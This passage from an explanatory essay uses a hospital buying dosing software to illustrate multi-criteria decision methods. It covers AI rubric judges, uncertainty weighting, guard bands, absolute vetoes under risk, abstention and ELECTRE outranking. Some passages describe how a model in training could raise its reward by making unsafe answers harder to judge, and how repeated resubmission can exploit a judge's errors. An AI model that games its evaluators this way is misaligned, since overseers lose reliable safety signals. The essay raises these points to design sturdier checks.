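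SMAA is more useful for showing what someone would have to believe to choose a release. A candidate's central weight vector is the average of the weights under which it comes first. If every combination of weights is equally likely, and Q and S are the only candidates, S's central weights are 0.5 for safety and about 0.17 for each other criterion. Q's are about 0.14 for safety and 0.29 for each of the others. A reviewer may find that Q's central weights give safety less importance than any hospital should, but Q also wins at weights much closer to S's, such as 0.3 for safety.

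### Judges that choose without a stated trade-off

Language models now do a lot of this kind of judging by comparing two answers against a rubric. Many rubrics list criteria but give no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested whether models notice that such a rubric may not determine a winner. They call it "silent value completion" when a model picks a winner without stating the extra premise that the choice requires. The term describes the verdict, whatever the model intended.

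The TradeoffBench benchmark uses simple tasks, such as addition and unit conversion, so a program can check every answer. Each answer passes or fails on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly pick 66 as larger than 11. The first includes all the required working but is too long, while the second is short but leaves out a required check. The rubric does not rank these two faults.

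The benchmark has 4,200 pairs. One answer dominates in 2,566 of them, the two answers match on every criterion in 289, and the criteria conflict in 1,345. In the main test, the judges saw only a list showing which answer, if either, was better on each criterion, so misreading the answers could not cause errors. The judges had instructions to pick a winner only if it dominated, to reply "underdetermined" if the criteria conflicted, and not to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

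Six open-weight models took this test without step-by-step reasoning. All six were right on every case of dominance and equality, but the share of the 1,345 conflicts in which they picked a winner ranged from 9% for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two answers to see which choices stayed the same. Across the six models, 577 did, and all of them favoured the answer that was better on more criteria, which is the majority rule that the instructions had banned. In the hospital example, that rule picks Q over S by three criteria to one, however much more the hospital cares about safety. Majority rule doesn't explain all the violations, though. For 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B picked the first answer in both orders, which is a position bias rather than an implicit trade-off between criteria.

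Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. The researchers tested three models on every possible combination of results on the five criteria, in three formats and both orders. The models wrongly picked a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgements with reasoning switched on, compared with 2,075 with it switched off. In one of the two errors, the model overlooked an entry. In the other, it acknowledged a four-to-one conflict but still picked the majority answer.

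This is good evidence that reasoning models can follow a rule about when not to choose. But most rubrics don't contain such a rule. Pan and colleagues therefore gave a stronger model, GPT-6.1-sol, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders (400 cases). The model never picked a winner under the explicit rule. In a second version, the instructions left the trade-offs open and asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall assessment. The model could explain itself or reply "underdetermined".

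| Response to the 400 conflicts with open trade-offs | Cases |
|---|---|
| Picked a winner and stated no premise | 119 (29.8%) |
| Picked a winner and stated a premise | 52 |
| Picked a winner with an ambiguous explanation | 5 |
| Replied "underdetermined" | 220 |
| Called the answers equal | 4 |

The model's own comparisons on the separate criteria showed a conflict in all 400 cases, so it hadn't missed them. It picked a winner much more often when the criteria were unevenly split, in 96% of cases with four against one compared with 5% of cases with one on each side.

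Choosing the option that wins on four criteria out of five is often sensible, and someone who asks for an overall assessment may well want that. But the model should have given its reason, because without it the reader can't tell whether the model counted criteria, put correctness first or did something else. When it did give a reason, it usually said it had counted criteria, and the reader could then reject the verdict if the option lost on safety.

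The 29.8% figure also applies only to these artificial tasks. Pan and colleagues ran a smaller test on real requests from MultiPref, a collection of human judgements of AI answers. When GPT-6.1-sol assessed the criteria itself and found a conflict, it picked a winner in 36 cases and stated a premise in 29 of those. The two versions of the TradeoffBench test differed in output format as well as in the rule, so the drop from 176 winners to none isn't due to the rule alone.

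### Supported verdicts that people disagree with

A verdict can follow from the stated preferences and still be wrong for the person it is meant for. In MultiPref, four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each gives an overall preference. Pan and colleagues removed the AI judge and applied the dominance rule to the human scores.

The rule contradicted a person's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%) when it used that person's own scores on the three criteria. When it used the average of the other three people's scores instead, it contradicted that person's preference in 780 of the same cases (28.8%). The increase came from people disagreeing about which answer was more helpful, truthful or harmless, not from averaging, since using just one other person's scores on a slightly smaller set gave 29.9%.

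Dominance requires no weights, so better information about trade-offs couldn't have prevented these errors. The hospital has the same problem if pharmacists score clarity but nurses use the screens. A release that dominates on the pharmacists' scores may be worse for the nurses, and every admissible weighting would then rank the wrong release higher.

AI judges add another source of disagreement. Pan and colleagues selected 23 MultiPref pairs in which all four people saw the same conflict between criteria, and gave them to four reasoning models with the explicit dominance rule. The share of usable responses in which the models still picked a winner ranged from 16 of 45 to 25 of 29. The models all followed the rule, but they had scored the criteria differently from the people and saw dominance where the people saw a conflict.

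Those 23 pairs also show that people can resolve the same conflict differently. In seven of them, some people preferred one answer overall and others preferred the other, although all four agreed on which answer was better on each criterion. In four of the seven, people who had given the same scores reached opposite verdicts, so no rule that uses only those scores can match everyone.

### Adding a premise on the record

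Calling Q and S "incomparable" doesn't tell a hospital manager which software to buy, but it does narrow the question. The reviewers only have to decide whether safety should weigh more than one third, not agree on four exact weights. This is equivalent to deciding whether 20 more points of safety are worth 10 fewer on each of the other criteria. If they agree that safety should weigh at least 0.35, they can buy S and record that premise with the decision. If a later panel lowers the minimum to 0.3, it can then see that the choice between Q and S is open again.

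Pan and colleagues call this explicit completion and tested it on HUMAINE, a set of human comparisons of AI models on four criteria, one of which covers trust, ethics and safety. Dominance settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. The researchers then declared that every weight is between 0.2 and 0.4. No single criterion can outweigh the other three together under this premise, so it settles every conflict of three against one. It settled another 756 comparisons, raising the share to 80.5%.

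Where the people had a preference, 3.9% of the added verdicts contradicted it, over four times the 0.9% rate for verdicts from dominance. A more cautious premise allowed the safety criterion a weight of up to 0.55, so three other criteria could no longer decide a comparison when safety alone opposed them. This left 238 of the 756 comparisons undecided and avoided 14 wrong verdicts. The premise still doesn't give safety a veto, because the other criteria can outweigh it if the weights are known more exactly.

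The researchers also tried to infer people's weights from their choices, as Greco and colleagues recommend. For each of 80 people in MultiPref, they took up to four earlier comparisons in which the criteria conflicted, and kept only the weights that fitted the person's choices. They found such weights for 78 people. The method settled 110 more of 4,847 later comparisons, but of the 106 added verdicts that could be checked against a clear preference, 16 (15%) were wrong. Four comparisons are very few, and well-chosen questions might give better results. The test suggests that the hospital should separately check verdicts that rely on an added premise, because their success rate can be poor even when the overall rate is good.

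A written premise can also be a pretext. Someone who wants S and knows that the threshold is one third can declare a minimum of 0.35 and appear to have reasoned their way to S. The hospital can make this harder by asking about safety trade-offs between imaginary releases before anyone sees the real releases' scores. If it is too late for that, the record should at least include the threshold, so that readers can see how little the declared minimum exceeds it.

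## Uncertain evidence and its effect on vetoes

Even with agreed weights, the hospital would not know whether R meets the safety floor of 50, because R's score is somewhere between 45 and 71.

### Pass, fail and undecided

The hospital can record the doubt by allowing three verdicts on each veto: pass, fail and undecided. A release that fails any veto fails overall, and one that passes every veto passes overall. Any other release is undecided overall.

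Suppose R also faces a second veto, which rules out screens that lead nurses to read micrograms as milligrams. If a nurse finds this fault in R, then R fails, and the hospital can cancel the remaining safety tests because no result could change that. If the screens are fine, R stays undecided. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap checks that are likely to find a failure. More evidence can turn "undecided" into a pass or a fail, but it can't reverse a fail that was correct.

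The rule does not account for the amount of doubt. A release with ten independent vetoes still open, and an 80% chance of passing each, has only an 11% chance of passing them all, yet it gets the same "undecided" verdict as a release with one small doubt. Similarly, if "pass" means that the hospital is 95% sure, a release with ten independent passes has only a 60% chance of meeting all ten standards. The three verdicts are useful only if the hospital also says how sure it has to be.

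### Guard bands

Factories face the same question whenever they check a part with an imperfect instrument. The standard guide for them is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology reprints as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It summarises a measurement by a best estimate y and a standard uncertainty u, which is the standard deviation of the values that the true quantity might have. If those values follow a normal distribution and the lower limit is T, the probability that the item meets the limit is

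p = Φ((y − T)/u),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose R's range of 45 to 71 is a 95% interval. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard uncertainties either side of the estimate, so the standard uncertainty u is 13/1.96, or about 6.6. R's estimate of 58 is 8 points above the floor, or 1.2 standard uncertainties, so R has an 89% chance of meeting the floor.

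The simplest decision rule is to compare 58 with 50 and pass R. The guide calls this simple acceptance, and under it an item that measures exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being bad. A guard band reduces the risk by moving the acceptance limit away from the real one. To keep the risk at or below 5%, the estimate must be at least 1.64 standard uncertainties above the floor, which for tests like R's means a measured score of at least 61. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, includes worked examples of rules like this, which accept an item when the probability of false acceptance is no more than a stated maximum.

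The hospital can put a second guard band below the floor and fail a release only if it is 95% sure that the release is unsafe, which requires a measured score of 39 or less. Releases that score between 39 and 61, including R, are undecided. If R's estimate stayed at 58, R would pass once the standard uncertainty fell to about 4.9. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so this would take a little under twice as many cases in total. The new cases would also change the estimate, however.

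Guard bands lead to the rejection of some good items. The guide illustrates this with a machine that makes precision resistors, one in ten of which is out of tolerance. Inspectors measure each resistor with a fast but imperfect meter and accept it only if the reading falls within limits slightly narrower than the permitted range. Out of every 100 resistors, they accept 84, of which about one is bad, and reject 16, of which 7 are good.

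The hospital's guard band is much wider relative to the error in its tests. A release whose true safety is 45 would pass 23% of the time under simple acceptance, but only 0.8% if it must score 61. However, a release whose true safety is 58, which is good enough, would reach 61 only a third of the time. The third verdict makes this more tolerable, because most of the sound releases that fall short go back for more tests instead of being rejected.

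The 11% also applies only if the hospital knew very little about R before testing it. If the same vendor's last twenty releases all scored around 80, R is probably safer than its own tests suggest. The guide allows for this by combining the measurement with earlier knowledge through Bayes' theorem.

### Ways to lose the uncertainty

Hospitals that want one number per release have to enter a value in R's safety column, and every obvious choice loses information the reviewers had.

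One option is to use the expected value. The 58 in the table is an expected value, and it doesn't show that R may be below the floor. A more careful reviewer might apply the floor first, giving R a total of 0 for every possible safety score below 50, and then average over the possibilities. This lowers R's total to about 64, behind Q and S, but good scores on other criteria can still make up for a possible failure, as they did when the hospital averaged two reviewers' gated totals for P. If R's maker raised the other three scores to 100, the average would rise to about 74 and R would come first, with the same 11% chance of being unsafe.

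Another choice is to fill the gap with a conventional number. If the maker of P had never submitted safety tests, for example, nobody would know about the 30.

| What the hospital enters for P's safety | P's weighted sum | Safety floor |
|---|---|---|
| The true score, 30 | 69 | fails |
| Zero | 57 | fails |
| The middle of the scale, 50 | 77 | passes |
| The average of Q, R and S, 72.7 | 86.1 | passes |
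| Nothing, with the other weights scaled up | 95 | not applied |

Entering zero happens to give the right verdict here, but it would give the same verdict to a safe release whose tests were late. The other three entries rank the most dangerous release first. They also give P's maker a strong reason not to test, or not to send in the results. If a missing score counts as average, every vendor that expects a below-average result does better by withholding it.

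The most tempting choice is to keep the score but reduce its weight, because that seems to respect the uncertainty. Suppose the hospital halves the weight on R's safety from 0.4 to 0.2 and scales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again. They become 0.25, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, and R's total is

0.25 × 58 + 0.375 × 80 + 0.25 × 85 + 0.125 × 70 = 74.5.

R's total therefore rises from 71.2 to 74.5 because its safety tests are incomplete. Its other scores average 80 at the hospital's weights, so its lower safety score was pulling the total down. Reducing the weight on any score below the average of the rest raises the total. Safety is S's best feature, so halving its weight would cut S's total from 69 to 63.75. A vendor who knows this will thoroughly document only its strong points.

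Giving less weight to uncertain measurements is statistically sound when they all measure the same thing. If two laboratories had tested R's safety, the hospital should give more weight to the more precise result. But accuracy and clarity are separate criteria from safety, and a delay at the testing laboratory doesn't change how much of either the hospital would give up for safety.

### A method that weights by confidence

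In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of weighting for judging AI-written text and report large gains. The usual practice is to give a language model a rubric, ask it whether an answer meets each criterion, and count the passes. All the judgements count equally, although some are much less certain than others. In the paper's example, a nervous user asks for help with a job interview. The judging model wrongly credits a curt answer with an empathetic tone, so that answer wins by four criteria to three over a warmer one that people prefer.

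Their method, Uncertainty-aware Rubric Weighting (URW), works in four steps:

1. It asks the judging model about each criterion six times, in different words with the same meaning. The majority becomes the verdict, with an even split counting as a pass.
2. It does the same for about 2,000 judgements with known correct labels, and records how far the share of "pass" replies was from the correct label (1 for pass, 0 for fail).
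3. It gives the new verdict a weight equal to the share of those recorded gaps that are at least as large as the gap between the new replies and their own majority. (The exact formula adds 1 to the count and to the total.)
4. It scales the weights to add up to 1 and sums the weights of the criteria that the answer passes.

If all six replies agree, the gap is zero and the weight before scaling is 1. The more the replies disagree, the smaller the weight.

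| Test | Equal weights | URW |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the answer people prefer, smallest gain of 15 settings | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Picking the answer people prefer, largest gain | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B after training, win rate on Arena-Hard | 61.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B after training, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond | 55.1% | 65.7% |
| GLM 4 9B after training, win rate on Arena-Hard | 30.0% | 48.7% |
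| GLM 4 9B after training, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The first two rows compare finished answers, using three judging models and five sets of human preferences. For the other rows, the researchers trained two small models with the rubric score as the reward, then tested them on open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). URW beat equal weights in every comparison. It also beat four other ways of using the uncertainty. Some of the gain on finished answers may come from breaking ties, since counting passes on a few criteria often gives two answers the same score, and a tie earned half credit.

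These results make sense if the criteria are mostly imperfect signs of which answer people would prefer. In that case, ignoring an uncertain sign is like trusting the better laboratory. The results don't show that the method is suitable for a veto. If an answer clearly passes four of a rubric's five criteria, and all six replies agree that it fails the fifth, which is about safety, it scores 0.8. If one of the six replies changes to "pass", and 15% of the recorded gaps are at least as large as the resulting gap, the verdict is still "fail", but its weight before scaling drops from 1 to about 0.15. The answer's score then rises to 4/4.15, or 0.96. A model in training could earn this higher score by making its unsafe answers harder to judge. Neither of the two tests after training would reveal this, because neither reports safety failures separately.

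URW guarantees that the probability of a verdict being correct and still getting a weight of α or less (before scaling) is at most α, if the new judgement resembles the 2,000 known ones in the sense that they could all have come in any order. Pan, Yang and colleagues point out that this does not ensure that wrong verdicts get low weights. The model can make the same mistake with all six wordings, and the wrong verdict then gets full weight. The guarantee also holds only on average across all criteria. If correct verdicts of a safety failure make up 2% of all judgements, every one of them could get a weight below 0.05 and the guarantee would still hold.

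A rubric with a safety veto could still use URW for the soft preferences. When the six replies on safety disagree too much, the safety verdict should be undecided and a person should review the answer.

### How errors add up

A set of vetoes can reject many sound candidates even when each check is fairly reliable. Suppose a candidate must clear ten floors, each of which wrongly fails 2% of sound candidates, and the errors are independent. A sound candidate passes all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the floors together reject about 18%. Reducing that to 5% would mean cutting each floor's error rate to about 0.5%, which requires either better tests or lower acceptance limits, but lower limits let more bad candidates through.

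False passes accumulate over attempts. If a check wrongly passes 1% of bad candidates, a vendor who submits 300 bad candidates gets at least one through with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Few software vendors would submit 300 releases, but a language model can write 300 answers in minutes, and a program that keeps any answer that passes will probably find one of the check's mistakes. To keep the chance of a bad candidate passing in 300 attempts to 5%, the check could wrongly pass no more than about 0.017% of bad candidates. A second independent test of everything that passes would lower that chance to about 3% if it also passes 1% of bad candidates, but it would reject more sound candidates. Otherwise the hospital can limit the number of attempts, or at least count them, since a pass on the first attempt is better evidence than a pass on the 300th.

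All these figures depend on the errors being independent. If one faulty instrument makes all ten floors fail the same sound candidates, the total wrongly rejected is 2% instead of 18%. If each floor wrongly fails a different group, the total is 20%. The hospital can't tell from the error rates alone where its total falls between those limits, so it needs to look at which candidates wrongly failed each floor. JCGM 106 doesn't do this calculation because it deals with items that have a single measured property, though it notes that its concepts extend to several.

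Correlated errors are more dangerous when the hospital relies on a second opinion. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous releases will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent. If half of each reviewer's misses instead come from a kind of fault that neither can recognise, both will miss about 5.3%, and a third reviewer with the same training would hardly reduce that. A panel of three copies of one language model has the same weakness.

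Correlation also changes what a vendor can gain from trying again. If the false passes come from random noise in the test, the vendor can resubmit the same release and may pass by luck. If they come from a blind spot, resubmitting the same release doesn't help, but a vendor who discovers the blind spot can exploit it every time. Fresh test cases protect against lucky resubmissions, but the hospital needs a different kind of test to protect against exploitation of a blind spot.

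### Absolute vetoes under risk

The way risks add up also threatens the idea that a veto is absolute. Philosophers have discussed this as a problem for moral theories that forbid certain acts, such as punishing an innocent person, however much good would come of them. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what such a theory should tell someone who isn't certain whether an act is of the forbidden kind. He considers three answers, each of which has a counterpart in the hospital, if all the releases have tests as imprecise as R's:

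- Any chance of a violation forbids the act. The hospital could then never buy anything. Even S, with a measured 90, has a chance of just under one in a billion of being below 50.
- Only a certain violation forbids the act. Then the veto never applies, because P, with a measured 30, has about a 0.1% chance of being above 50.
- A violation forbids the act if its probability exceeds some threshold. This is what guard bands do, and it is the only one of the three that a hospital could follow. But acceptable risks can then add up to an unacceptable one.

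Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, use a case about two skiers to illustrate a problem with thresholds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and shooting that skier is the only way to save them. Shooting is right if the skier is trying to kill the group and absolutely forbidden if the skier is innocent. Each skier has an independent probability p of being innocent, so the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². Suppose shooting is forbidden when the risk of killing an innocent person exceeds 5%. If p is 4%, shooting either skier is permissible, but shooting both carries a risk of 7.8% and is forbidden. It would be odd if permissibility depended on whether the marksman shot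 the skiers separately or hit both with one bullet.

The hospital is in the same position if it buys one release for adults and another for children, each with a 4% chance of being below the floor. Under a 5% threshold, each purchase is acceptable on its own, but a single contract for both is not if the threshold applies to the whole contract.

One reply is to apply the threshold to everything the decision maker does, so that the second purchase becomes unacceptable once the hospital has made the first. Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal courts. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the total risk over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed it. And if each juror had to count only the risks from their own earlier cases, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. A national regulator that approved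 medical software would have a similar problem, since every approval would make the next one harder, however good the product.

Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, sets a limit on the risk to each person. The two skiers are different people, and neither has more than a 4% chance of being wronged, so the rule permits shooting both. The children's software likewise puts no adult at risk. But the problem returns if the same patient depends on both releases. Huemer also shows that the rule can recommend terrible choices. With a limit of 10%, it forbids killing one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Yet it allows a soldier to end a war by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people, because none of them faces a risk above 10%.

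A third reply is to ignore very small chances. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and lists several philosophers who use it to make absolute rules workable. Discounting deals with the one-in-a-billion chance that S is unsafe, but it doesn't solve the problem of addition, because someone who ignores a 1% chance 300 times has probably ignored a real violation.

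Huemer avoids the paradox by giving up absolute priority. If a violation that is certain to happen counts against an act with a large but finite weight W, then a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W, and risks add up without paradox. A related proposal caps the benefits, so that the prohibition stays absolute when the violation is certain. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never count for more than 100 units in total, and killing an innocent person counts for 1,000 units against an act. Saving lives then never justifies a killing that is certain, however many are saved, but saving enough of them can justify up to a 10% risk of killing an innocent person.

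The hospital could deduct 1,200 points from a release that falls below the floor. Accuracy, clarity and affordability can add at most 60 points to a release's total, so they couldn't make up for any risk of failure above 5%. R, with its 11% risk, would lose about 137 points and still be blocked. A release with a 4% risk would lose 48 points, which it could make up for by averaging more than 80 on the other three criteria. If two releases are each worth buying on these terms, buying both is worthwhile too.

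An absolutist can object that this isn't a real veto. If the hospital adds up points across many purchases, the benefits of enough good ones would outweigh one that is certainly dangerous. A ceiling on the hospital's total benefits would prevent this, but near the ceiling extra benefits would count for almost nothing and the hospital would become extremely cautious.

The finite penalty is still the most useful of these replies for an institution, because it justifies the threshold. Critics of thresholds complain that nobody can say why the limit should be 0.1% and not 0.2%. Here the 5% comes from 60/1,200, so anyone who disagrees with it can dispute the 1,200. The hospital can still treat the floor as absolute for releases it knows to be below 50, and use the penalty only to decide how much risk to accept for the others.

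The hospital should also keep track of the total risk across releases. If it buys 25 releases with a 4% risk each, it should expect one of them to be unsafe and plan how to find it. The encyclopedia quotes Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On that view, the hospital also has to ask whether the patients who face the risk from new dosing software are the ones who benefit from it.

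### Who has to prove what

If 95% confidence is required in either direction, the evidence is not strong enough to establish that R is safe or that it is unsafe. If the hospital has to act before further tests, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The hospital doesn't buy R if the maker has to show that it is safe, but does buy it if an objector has to show that it is unsafe.

JCGM 106 describes both guarded acceptance, which puts the burden of proof on the candidate, and guarded rejection, which puts it on the objector. One of its two examples of guarded rejection is a speeding ticket. If a radar's standard uncertainty is 2% of the speed, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit need a reading of about 107 km/h. The other example is a screening test for nandrolone, a steroid that is banned as a growth promoter in farm animals but occurs naturally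 in some of them. The threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, but a laboratory treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or more. A suspect sample leads to a confirmation test rather than straight to a punishment.

The choice should depend partly on how bad each mistake would be. Let L be the harm from accepting an unsafe release and G the loss from rejecting a safe one. If p is the probability that the release is unsafe, accepting it is better on average when p × L is less than (1 − p) × G. A 5% limit is therefore right if L is 19 times G. R has an 11% risk, so the hospital should accept it only if L is less than about eight times G. For dosing software, L is probably much larger than that, unless the old software is also causing deaths.

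Who can produce the evidence also matters. R's maker can run more tests, while a nurse who suspects a fault usually can't. Putting the burden of proof on the objector also rewards makers for imprecise tests. Suppose P's safety tests had a standard uncertainty of 20 instead of 6.6. An objector would need a measured score of 17 or less to be 95% sure that P was below the floor, so the hospital would have to accept P with its score of 30. If the burden were on the candidate, the same poor tests would raise the score that P needed from 61 to 83, which would give its maker a strong reason to improve them.

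This is a strong argument for making vendors prove that new products are safe. It is weaker for software already in use, because withdrawing it can also harm patients. A hospital might reasonably refuse to buy R, which scores 58, but keep an installed product with the same score while running more tests. In both cases, the hospital should record the verdict as undecided.

### Abstaining with a limit on errors

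A language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to when it should abstain from judging, partly because models are often biased towards whichever answer comes first. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) propose a way to set the cutoff for abstaining so that no more than a chosen share of the accepted judgements are wrong.

SCOPE has a model compare two answers, A and B, in both orders, and averages the two probabilities the model gives for A being better. If that probability is 0.9 when A comes first but only 0.3 when A comes second, the average is 0.6. This is close to an even split, so SCOPE treats the judgement as very uncertain, although either order alone would have looked fairly decisive.

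The next step uses comparisons for which people have already given the correct answer. For each possible cutoff, SCOPE counts the judgements it would accept (n) and the number of those that are wrong (k). With a target error rate of α, it allows the cutoff only if

k − αn ≤ −1, or equivalently n ≥ (k + 1)/α.

A target of 10% therefore requires at least 10 accepted judgements if none are wrong, 20 if one is wrong, or 60 if five are wrong. The extra 1 is a safety margin for the next, unseen case. SCOPE picks the most permissive cutoff that meets the condition, and if none does, the model abstains every time. Badshah and colleagues prove that the error rate among accepted judgements on new cases is then at most α, provided the new cases resemble the old ones in the same sense as for URW.

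The researchers tested SCOPE on 2,000 comparisons from each of three collections of human preferences, with four open-weight models as judges. Without abstention, the smallest model disagreed with people on about a quarter of the comparisons. With a target error rate of 10%, the actual rate among accepted judgements was 9.7% to 9.9%, and SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgements as simpler methods under the same limit. They had removed the pairs that people considered tied, so the test left out some of the cases in which a judge should abstain.

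A hospital could use the same idea for a safety check, but it would have to change what the guarantee covers. SCOPE's guarantee allows about 100 errors in 1,000 accepted judgements, and all 100 could be dangerous releases that the judge called safe. For a veto, the hospital should calibrate "safe" verdicts separately, with a much lower limit on errors. For a 1% limit, it would need examples that include at least 100 accepted "safe" verdicts if none is wrong, or 200 if one is.

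The guarantee also fails if vendors adapt their submissions to the judge's decisions. A vendor who submits variations until the judge accepts one is no longer sending cases like those in the calibration set. The hospital would have to recalibrate on recent submissions, including rejected ones, and check some of the accepted releases by hand.

Abstaining also creates work, because somebody has to decide the cases the judge declines. If no one is available, whoever runs the system will be tempted to count each abstention as half a pass or leave it out of the average. Either choice would again put a number in place of R's missing safety results when the total is calculated.

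## Outranking methods, worked through

The hospital can reject P with a floor, but so far it has had to use a weighted sum to compare the remaining releases. Outranking methods compare candidates in pairs instead of giving each a total. Bernard Roy, a French operational researcher, developed the first in the 1960s, after a team at the consultancy SEMA ran into problems using a weighted sum to help firms choose new activities. He called it ELECTRE, from the French for "elimination and choice expressing the reality", and the name now covers a family of methods.

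For Roy, one candidate outranks another if there is enough support for saying that it is at least as good as the other, and no strong objection to saying so. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, compares this to a vote. Each criterion has a number of votes, a large enough majority carries the claim, and a minority can block it if its opposition is strong enough. The weights are therefore numbers of votes rather than rates of exchange.

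### How ELECTRE III compares two candidates

ELECTRE III, from 1978, gives every claim of the form "a is at least as good as b" a credibility between 0 and 1. Each criterion has up to three thresholds:

- The indifference threshold, q, is the largest shortfall that doesn't count against a.
- The preference threshold, p, is the shortfall at which the criterion stops supporting a altogether.
- The veto threshold, v, is the shortfall at which the criterion blocks the claim.

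Suppose the hospital sets q at 5 and p at 15 on every criterion, and v at 35 on safety only. Let d be b's score minus a's on a given criterion. *Construct your own ELECTRE method*, by Kadziński, Mieszkowski and colleagues, sets out the calculation along with many variants. The calculation has four steps.

1. Each criterion gets a concordance c, which measures its support for the claim. It is 1 if d is at most q, 0 if d is at least p, and (p − d)/(p − q) in between. The overall concordance C is the weighted sum of these values, with weights that add up to 1.
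2. Each criterion with a veto threshold gets a discordance D, which measures its objection. It is 0 if d is at most p, 1 if d is at least v, and (d − p)/(v − p) in between. (Kadziński and colleagues print the middle case the wrong way round, so that the objection would shrink as the shortfall grew.)
3. The credibility equals C unless some discordance exceeds C. For each criterion where that happens, the method multiplies the credibility by (1 − D)/(1 − C).
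4. The claim holds if its credibility reaches a cut-off, which the hospital sets at 0.65.

Take the claim that R is at least as good as S, with R's safety at 58. R is ahead on accuracy, clarity and affordability, which together have 0.6 of the weight. Its safety is 32 points lower, so safety gives no support and C is 0.6. The discordance on safety is (32 − 15)/(35 − 15) = 0.85. This exceeds 0.6, so the credibility is

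0.6 × (1 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.225.

The table gives all twelve claims. The ranges in brackets show what happens as R's safety varies from 45 to 71.

| Claim | Concordance | Discordance on safety | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P at least as good as Q | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Q at least as good as P | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| P at least as good as R | 0.6 | 0.65 (0 to 1) | 0.525 (0 to 0.6) |
| R at least as good as P | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
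| P at least as good as S | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| S at least as good as P | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Q at least as good as R | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| R at least as good as Q | 0.72 (0.6 to 1) | 0 (0 to 0.5) | 0.72 (0.6 to 1) |
| Q at least as good as S | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| S at least as good as Q | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| R at least as good as S | 0.6 | 0.85 (0.2 to 1) | 0.225 (0 to 0.6) |
| S at least as good as R | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

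S ranks above Q because only the claim in S's favour reaches 0.65. S is 10 points behind Q on three criteria, halfway between the two thresholds, so S gets half of each criterion's votes. Q is 20 points behind S on safety and gets none of the votes for that criterion.

R and S are incomparable because neither claim reaches the cut-off, and this would be true at any safety score R might have. The hospital therefore has no reason to pay for more tests to rank these two. Under the weighted sum, the tests would seem useful, because R's total could be anywhere from 66 to 76.4, a range that includes S's 69. More tests could help rank R and Q, because R outranks Q if R's safety score is at least 56.25, and the two are incomparable if it is lower. The probability that R's score is at least 56.25 is about 60% if its true score follows the normal distribution used for the guard bands. The hospital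 also needs the tests to find out whether R meets the floor.

### Shortlists

P is incomparable with every other release. Its safety prevents it from outranking any of them, but its lead on the other criteria prevents them from outranking it.

This matters when the hospital wants a shortlist. ELECTRE I, the original method, looks for a kernel, which is a set of candidates where no member outranks another and at least one member outranks each candidate outside the set. Here the kernel is P, R and S, so the method drops only Q, which meets the floor, and keeps P, which doesn't. The veto threshold stops P from winning a comparison but can't remove it from the list, so the hospital has to apply its floor before using the method.

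Later members of the family differ in how they compare candidates and in the kind of result they give.

| Method | Result | How it compares candidates |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRE I | Shortlist | Each criterion supports the claim or doesn't |
| ELECTRE IS | Shortlist | Adds indifference and preference thresholds |
| ELECTRE II | Partial ranking | Uses two outranking relations, one stricter than the other |
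| ELECTRE III | Partial ranking | Gives each claim a credibility |
| ELECTRE IV | Partial ranking | Uses thresholds but no weights |
| ELECTRE TRI | Classes | Compares candidates with fixed profiles |

ELECTRE III normally uses a procedure called distillation, which builds one ranking from the top down and another from the bottom up, then combines them. A single fixed cut-off, used here instead, is easier to follow and is enough for four releases.

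### Sorting against reference profiles

ELECTRE TRI puts each candidate into one of several ordered classes by comparing it with imaginary candidates, called profiles, that mark the boundaries. Suppose the hospital has three classes: unfit, usable and excellent. The profile between unfit and usable has a score of 50 on every criterion, and the profile between usable and excellent has 80.

There are two ways to assign a release. The cautious rule starts at the top and places the release just above the first boundary that it outranks. The generous rule starts at the bottom and places it just below the first boundary that outranks it without being outranked in return. With the same weights, thresholds and cut-off as before, the results are:

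| Release | Cautious rule | Generous rule |
|---|---|---|
| P | unfit | excellent |
| Q | usable | usable |
| R | usable, or excellent if its safety is at least 67.5 | usable, or excellent if its safety is at least 67.5 |
| S | usable | usable |

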